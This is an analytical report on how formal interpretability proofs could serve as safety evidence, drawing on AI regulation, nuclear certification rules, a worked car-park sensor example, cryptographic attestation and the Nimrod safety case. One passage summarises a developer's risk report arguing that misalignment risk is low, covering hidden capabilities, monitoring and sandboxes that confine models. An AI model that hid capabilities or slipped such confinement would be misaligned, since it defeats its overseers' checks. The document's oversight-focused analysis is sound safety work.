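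Most new models also need evaluation by outsiders independent of the provider. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. One expert working at the pace Benjamin Pierce managed with seL4's main theorem could study perhaps four theorems of that depth in that time. The evaluators' access may include a model's internal activity and raw outputs, but the code doesn't mention the weights, which are needed to check an interpretability proof.

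### State laws and an unpublished federal framework

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers choose how to manage risks but requires them to disclose the evidence, and state bodies can check what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require a published safety framework, which explains how a developer evaluates catastrophic risks, and a "system card" on each frontier model's capabilities and risks. The legal publication Lawfare notes that some provisions apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

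The evidence thus goes to the public as well as to state officials. A developer could put a proof in a system card, but neither law requires a proof or a safety case. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the safety frameworks should be. They also think the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, which would matter for a proof that few officials could judge.

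A voluntary federal framework, which grew out of an executive order of June 2026, gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November. A developer therefore can't know whether the government's testers would read a proof, or what they would want alongside it.

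Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's conditions for independence include a requirement that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is similar to the nuclear rule. If the access extends to the weights, METR could in principle rerun the computation behind an interpretability proof, which a reader of a system card cannot do.

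### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's risk report

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit could mean a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

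None of the five elements is about formal proof. But Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, so the risk assessments could include an interpretability proof. The proposal has no legal force. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

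Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what such an assessment might contain. Its August edition uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions, is low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that the list of threats is sufficient, which resembles a side-claim in Assurance 2.0. The support comes from experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour, and monitoring. A proof about an operating-system kernel could strengthen the part on sandboxes, which confine a model during training and tests. An interpretability proof has no obvious place yet, because nobody has formally defined a hidden capability.

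| Rules or proposal | Who reads the evidence | Safety case | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear common position | Regulator and independent assessors | Yes, as a "safety demonstration" | Earns credit on seven conditions |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | Detailed justification, no fixed structure | Not named; "quantitative safety guarantees" are one possible mitigation |
| California and New York laws | The public and state officials | No; safety framework and system cards | Not required |
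| US voluntary framework | Federal government | Requirements unpublished | Unknown |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | Risk assessment | Not among the five elements |

The nuclear and AI rules differ most in their timing. A nuclear regulator agrees to the types of evidence before the project begins. The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day the model goes on the market, and in some cases up to 15 business days later. The code requires the provider to send its general framework earlier, but not to get the AI Office's agreement to it. A company could spend a year on a proof without knowing whether the AI Office would give it any weight.

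The AI rules are more open to new methods than the nuclear rules. The code sets no condition such as prior use of a method, and Samwald and colleagues want regulators and companies to recognise innovations that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A developer could include a novel proof in a Model Report more easily than in a nuclear licence application, but the rules do not define how it would be credited.

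### A small network against the nuclear rules

The Max-of-4 network of Gross and colleagues makes a good test because few networks have a more complete interpretability proof, and because reactors often measure the same quantity with several sensors. Suppose a plant used the network to pick the highest of four temperature readings from one pipe, each on a scale from 0 to 63. A real plant should instead use a few lines of ordinary code, which find the largest number without error.

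The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31 per cent, which leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs unproved, or almost 5 per cent. The limit for the software-based shutdown system at Sizewell B is 0.1 per cent. The average also treats every combination of readings as equally likely, but four sensors on one pipe would nearly always agree closely. Near-equal inputs such as 51, 51, 52, 51 are the hard ones for this network, so the bound might be useless for real readings.

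The score also doesn't suit its purpose, because it counts an answer of 51 instead of 52 as being as bad as an answer of 8, while an engineer would care mainly about large errors. The theorem is true and its proof is valid, but they would earn little credit under the first condition.

| Nuclear requirement | Max-of-4 network | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a safety claim | Small | None yet; no useful proof covers the whole model |
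| Documented limits | Largely met, including the gap left by rounding | Possible |
| Readable specification | Met; it takes one line | Not met; nobody has written one |
| Prior use on comparable properties | Not met | Not met |
| Qualified tools | Not met; the bound comes from ordinary numerical software | Not met |
| Independent assessment of the final version | Possible; an assessor can also run every input | Possible only with the weights |
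| Evidence plan agreed at the start | Possible | Possible, but no AI rule provides for one |

Interpretability proofs have one practical advantage under rules that require fresh evidence after each change. After retraining, the producer only has to rerun the computation, whereas one modest change to seL4 took about a person-year to re-prove. But retraining can also change how a network works, which may make the new bound vacuous.

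More work could fix several of the failures in the table. Someone could turn the proof into a machine-checked certificate and prove a statement about near-equal sensor readings. A lack of prior use is harder to fix, because the applicant can't supply it through more work. CompCert had years of industrial use, including in nuclear plants, before it first earned credit in avionics in 2026. Interpretability proofs have been used only in research on small networks. Network verifiers have checked many properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but as a benchmark and not as evidence in a certification.

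An applicant could argue that much of the method already has a record, since proof checkers have long been used in critical software. The applicant could add that the explanation of a network needs no history of successful use, because a mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but not make it false. This argument holds for the proof itself, but not for the new steps that connect the proof to the plant: the match between the formal network and the running one, the choice of inputs, and the score. The sensor example went wrong at two of these steps.

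The task force accepts that alternatives to a common position may sometimes suffice, but expects them to be hard to justify. Some applicant also has to go first, and a first use is easier to defend where a wrong bound would do little harm. The AI rules could help because they don't require prior use. If developers attached proofs to their Model Reports alongside ordinary tests, and recorded whether the bounds held in operation, later applicants would have the objective evidence that nuclear regulators ask for.

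## Preparing and judging a submission built on an interpretability proof

The Max-of-4 network would be given little credit under the nuclear rules, but it is small enough to illustrate everything an applicant should give an assessor. Suppose a company uses one to control the fans in an underground car park. Four sensors measure carbon monoxide on a scale from 0 to 63, the network picks the highest reading, and the fans run at full speed if its output is above 30. A separate alarm warns people when the gas reaches a dangerous level, so a wrong output would do limited harm.

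Gross and colleagues published an average bound of 0.9531, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. But a submission concerns one network, so the company has to run the computation C on that network's weights. Suppose the result is exactly 0.9531 and the company has also written the general argument Q in a formal language.

### What the company submits

The submission opens with the theorem in plain words:

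*There are 16,777,216 possible sets of four readings. For at least 15,990,365 of them, this network gives its highest score to the largest reading, if the arithmetic is exact.*

The formal statement follows, here in a notation close to Lean's:

```
theorem max_of_4_bound :
  15990365 ≤ count (fun t : Fin 4 → Fin 64 =>
    ∀ j, j ≠ largest t →
      score W t j < score W t (largest t))
```

Here t is a set of four readings, W is the table of weights, and "score W t j" is the network's score for answer j. The sign < makes a tie count as an error. A reader also has to check the definitions of "largest" and "score". If "score" left out the network's direct path, for example, the theorem would be true of a different network from the one installed.

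Next comes the list of premises. Each has an owner, the person who must answer for it, and its own evidence:

| Premise | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Score" describes the network's real design | Independent reader | Review; comparison of scores on random inputs |
| The controller runs the weights W | Installer | Hash check at every start |
| Rounding on the controller changes few answers | Developer | A proved limit, or a run of every input on the device |
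| Four valid readings arrive, each from 0 to 63 | Sensor supplier | Range checks, calibration records |
| Readings in use resemble those the theorem assumes | Car park operator | Sensor logs |
| The fans obey the controller | Maintenance firm | Monthly test |
| The proof checker and its logic are sound | Assessor | Current version, second checker |

Gross and colleagues describe two missing pieces of proof for the rounding premise. The first would show that C's results in floating-point and exact arithmetic differ by at most some small number ε. The second would show that the accuracies of the exact network and the running one differ by at most ε′. The running network's accuracy would then be at least 0.9531 − ε − ε′. If the certificate does C's arithmetic exactly, ε is 0. The company could find ε′ by running all 16.8 million inputs on the controller, but that would also give the running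 network's exact accuracy and make the proof unnecessary. Nobody could run every input for a network that takes 20 numbers, so ε′ would need a proof.

The rerun instructions give the checker's name and version, every file with its hash, the commands, the expected running time and the axioms the checker should report. They should also include a test that must fail. For example, replacing 15,990,365 in the theorem with 16,777,217, which is one more than the number of inputs, makes the theorem false, so a checker that still accepts it is broken or isn't reading the file.

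The company identifies the weights by their hash, because a training seed alone does not determine them. Gross and colleagues publish the seed of the network they studied most closely, 613947648, but the same seed can produce slightly different weights with another software version or processor.

Then the company lists what the theorem leaves out:

- how far off a wrong answer is
- a broken or missing sensor
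- gas in a corner that no sensor covers
- how long the network takes to answer
- whether 30 is the right threshold

The last part lists the events that void the proof. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI system's risks can change through fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolding, meaning the software around the model. A hash of the weights reveals only some of these changes, so the company needs other ways to notice the rest:

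| Event | What stops being true | Does the weight hash reveal it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The theorem is about other weights | Yes | Run C again |
| Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits | The weights and the arithmetic both differ | Only if someone hashes the converted weights | Run C on the converted weights |
| New chip or software library | Rounding may differ | No | Find ε′ again |
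| New prompt, or new code that prepares the inputs | The inputs follow another pattern | No | Recalculate the bound for the new inputs |
| New tools, or a new use for the answer | A wrong answer can do other harm | No | Repeat the hazard analysis |

Unlike the car park network, a language model usually has a prompt, written by whoever deploys it. Changing that prompt changes every input to the model without changing its weights. Giving the model a new tool would be like using the car park network's output to open the fire doors as well.

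### What the bound allows

The theorem permits up to 786,851 wrong answers. If this network is like the average one, it makes about 13,000, but the proof doesn't rule out the larger number. The proof also doesn't limit how bad the errors are. In every one of those cases, the true maximum could be 60 while the network answers 5 and the fans stay slow. With a different scoring rule, the company could have asked how often the answer and the true maximum are on the same side of 30, which would have been more useful. It would have needed to choose that rule based on the hazard before work on the proof began.

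Average accuracy doesn't show how well a network will perform when someone deliberately chooses inputs it gets wrong. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it on all the inputs, record the ones it gets wrong, and then feed it only those, which reduces its accuracy to zero.

The proof contains results for individual inputs as well as the average, though, so the company could keep a record of which inputs C verified. A short program could look up each new set of readings and run the fans at full speed if the set isn't on the record. An attacker could then waste electricity but could not use the network's errors to keep the fans slow, if the other premises hold.

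Even without an attacker, real readings won't follow the pattern that the theorem assumes, in which every set is equally likely. Let r be the largest factor by which any set of readings is likelier in use than the theorem assumes. The wrong sets then occur at most r times as often as before, so:

*error rate in use ≤ r × 0.0469*

This limit reaches 100 per cent at r = 1/0.0469, or about 21.3. Beyond that, the bound is vacuous.

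| Readings in use | r | Proved limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| All sets equally likely | 1 | 4.69% |
| Some sets twice as likely | 2 | 9.38% |
| Never above 31, otherwise equally likely | 16 | 75.0% |
| Never above 29, otherwise equally likely | 20.7 | 97.1% |
| All four between 0 and 6 for half the time | At least 3,494 | None |

The fourth row is easy to confirm by counting. Only 810,000 (30⁴) sets have no reading above 29, and the theorem allows 786,851 errors, so the network could be wrong on nearly all of these sets. The last row, which might describe a car park that is empty at night, also covers the range in which the network's copying can fail.

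The operator can't establish r by counting log entries. A year of readings taken once a minute has 525,600 entries, so a set that appears only once has an observed frequency about 32 times the probability the theorem assumes. A ratio that large makes the bound vacuous.

Dividing the inputs into groups works better. C already bounds the errors group by group, so the company can change the weights in the average without new mathematics. Suppose the proof allows errors on 20 per cent of the sets with no reading above 31, and on 3.67 per cent of the others. Those figures are invented, but they average to 4.69 per cent when all sets are equally likely. If the car park's readings stay at or below 31 for 90 per cent of the time, the new limit is:

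*0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 3.67% = 18.4%*

The formula with r would give 67.5 per cent for the same car park. The better figure also assumes that the sets within each group are still equally likely, and the company can weaken that assumption by using more groups. Gross and colleagues warn that a bound may still be poor if the readings differ too much from the training data, because C may have used little computation on the inputs that matter.

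### Connecting the certificate to the running model

A certificate applies to a specific set of weights, so someone has to show that those weights produce the answers people receive. The car park's owner has the controller, so an engineer can read out its weights and compare their hash with that of the certified version. The hash should also cover the files that prepare the inputs and run the network. A match still only shows what is stored on the device, because an attacker who has changed the program that loads the file could make it load a different one.

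Hardware attestation covers part of that gap. A chip with a secret key records the hash of the software it loads and signs the record, so someone can check it remotely with the manufacturer's public key. Attestation takes much less computation than a proof of every answer, because the chip only adds a short signed message to its normal work. But the customer has to trust the chip's maker, firmware, and resistance to physical tampering, so all three belong in the trusted computing base.

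A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version that proves each layer separately, with a proof of about 7 kilobytes per layer, so many machines can share the work. The customer checks the commitment against the model identity the provider has announced.

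Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *DiFR* (2025) collected earlier results for LLaMA-2, an open language model. One system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for the version with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the version with 13 billion. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days, which *DiFR* calls impractical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to produce a proof for the smaller version and 2.36 seconds to check it.

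The newest figures are lower, although the studies cover different operations, so their times are not directly comparable. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, tested models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters on passages of 512 tokens. Proving the operations it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half, but only once for each version of the weights.

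Customers who can accept a weaker guarantee have options that require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The check can miss a false value that is not on that path. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, the check takes 12.44 milliseconds, and the protocol requires sending about 3.4 megabytes of data.

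*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that new weights came from fine-tuning on approved data under a stated policy. Proving one training step took 16.8 seconds in the less demanding setting, so 10,000 steps would take about two days on one machine. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. An assessor would then know how the weights changed, but the company would still have to run C again to get a bound for the new weights.

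| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is the one in the theorem | That the machine runs this file |
| Attestation | This chip loaded this software | That the chip, its firmware and its keys are sound |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The committed weights gave this answer | That the answer is right |
| Check along a path | The revealed values are consistent | The rest of the computation |
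| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | The change followed the stated rules | How the new weights behave |

None of these methods establishes that the inputs resemble those in the theorem. Zero-knowledge systems usually calculate with whole numbers, so a provider may have to convert the network first. The bound must then apply to the converted network.

A provider that wants to keep its weights secret could in principle use one cryptographic commitment to them in two proofs. The first would show that C returns the bound of 0.9531 for the committed weights, and the second would show that each answer came from those weights. An outsider could then check that the bound applies to the model behind the service without seeing the model. This would be excessive for the car park model, which has only 8,300 weights, and the company should hand over the file instead.

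### The assessor's questions

Running the checker takes little effort, so it is tempting to do it first. An assessor should leave it until late, because a message that the proof is valid makes the rest of the file look better than it is. A more useful order is:

1. What harm could the system do, and what does the applicant claim about it?
2. Which step of the safety case needs this theorem, and what would change if the theorem were false?
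3. Who wrote the formal statement, and when?
4. What does the statement say, once someone independent has read every definition?
5. Is it about the weights, the arithmetic and the inputs in use?
6. Does every premise have an owner and evidence of its own?
7. Does the checker accept the certificate on the assessor's machine?

In the car park example, the second question would already expose the main weakness. The safety case requires the fans to run fast when the gas is above 30, but the theorem is about the number of exact matches.

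The assessor should recheck some things without the applicant's help, including the hash of the installed controller (not of the copy in the submission) and, if Q has no machine-checked proof, C itself. C must never overstate the accuracy of any network, so the assessor can test it on networks whose accuracy is known. For example, a network that always answers 63 is right whenever one of the readings is 63, which is 6.1 per cent of the time. If C returns more than 0.061 for that network, the certificate is worthless.

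The assessor should also test the running system. An average Max-of-4 network makes about 8 mistakes on 10,000 random inputs. If the controller makes 100, something has changed since the company measured it, even though its accuracy of 99 per cent is still well above the proved bound. Because a loose bound can miss such a change, the submission should also give the measured accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving a bound, and a company may likewise train 151 networks and submit the one with the best result. That would be cherry-picking in an experiment, but it does no harm in a proof, because the proven bound C can't exceed a network's true accuracy, however the network was selected. Changing the statement late, however, is a sign of trouble, and nuclear regulators ask for an early evidence plan partly to prevent it. If the company failed to prove that the fans always start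 in time and then presented average accuracy as its safety requirement, dated drafts of the specification would reveal the change.

Other signs are easier to spot:

- The applicant quotes the published average of 0.9531 and has no run of C on its own weights.
- A precondition excludes the difficult inputs, such as sets with two nearly equal readings.
- The summary gives a percentage without saying which inputs it is a percentage of.
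- A theorem about the network reappears in the conclusion as a claim about the car park.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a bay without fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

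The Nimrod safety case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, which quotes the inquiry. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a box-ticking exercise. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

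*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the ministry had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrods took part, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The manufacturers had not properly closed off or mitigated 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

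A careful reader could have found those open risks, but the amount of paper made careful reading less likely. A certificate could have the same effect. Its proof may run to a million correct lines while three of the seven premises in the table above have no evidence. Haddon-Cave also warns that people find "a false comfort in complexity" in GSN diagrams, some of which he has seen run to several yards. He passes on a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about diagrams that declare all identified hazards acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to a log that doesn't fully support that claim. A submission that said "All premises justified, see certificate" would mislead in the same way, because a certificate never justifies its own premises.

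### Leveson's criticism and the defenders' reply

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has investigated many major accidents, thinks the problem extends beyond one bad document. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People writing such an argument tend to collect the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists this confirmation bias as one of Leveson's three main criticisms. The others are that developers write the argument after finishing the system, when it can no longer influence the design, and that they treat it as paperwork.

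Leveson's statement on offshore drilling, in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. She also objects to equating safety with component reliability, because accidents can come from interactions among components that have not failed. A verified network, a working fan and an accurate sensor could still let gas build up if the sensor hangs next to the fresh-air inlet.

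An interpretability proof is open to all of these criticisms. A company can only begin the proof once it has trained the network, so the work comes late, and the people who do it want it to succeed. Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint from Greenblatt about frontier AI. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

Defenders accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call confirmation bias a credible risk. They reject the assumption that developers always write safety cases at the end, since the method's founders wanted them developed alongside the design from the start. They also admit that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, but they say the same is true of most safety activities, so the question should be whether safety cases work better than the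 alternatives, and where. That is a fair question, but defenders still bear the burden of proof until somebody does the studies.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he did not want to abandon them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind everyone that their purpose is to manage risk, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. He also wanted shorter documents, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. For the car park, that means asking the attendants, who may know that delivery vans idle under sensor 3 every morning.

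To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins proposes looking for challenges after each step of the argument. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a set of readings that includes a 45 and gets the answer 12. An undercutting challenge questions the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example by pointing out that the car park is empty half the time and the bound is therefore vacuous. He would also separate the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. The claim that the fans start in time belongs in the risk argument, and the soundness of the proof checker belongs in the confidence argument, so that discussing the checker doesn't draw attention away from the hazards.

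This reply is convincing for applicants who want to find faults in their own work. Hawkins adds an independent review because some may not, but a reviewer sees only what the applicant has written down. An assessor can therefore ask to see which challenges the applicant considered and what changed as a result. An applicant who found no challenges in six months of work on a proof probably wasn't looking for them.

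### Wording the claim

Most readers of a safety case will see only its summary, so the wording there matters as much as the theorem. Each claim on the left goes further than the proof or misdescribes it:

| Overclaim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The network is 95.31 per cent accurate." | "In exact arithmetic, it is right on at least 95.31 per cent of all possible sets of readings." |
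| "At most 4.69 per cent of its answers in the car park will be wrong." | "At most 9.38 per cent will be wrong if no set of readings is more than twice as likely as the theorem assumes and the listed premises hold." |
| "The proof confirms how the network works." | "An explanation of the network led to this bound, which holds even if the explanation is wrong." |
| "Cryptography guarantees that the answers are safe." | "Each answer came from the weights with this commitment." |
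| "The ventilation system is formally verified." | "One step, choosing the highest reading, has a proved average accuracy. Tests and reviews support the other steps." |

The first overclaim also understates the network's accuracy, which is probably above 99.9 per cent. A company that wants credit for the higher figure should present it separately as a measurement and say which inputs it tested.
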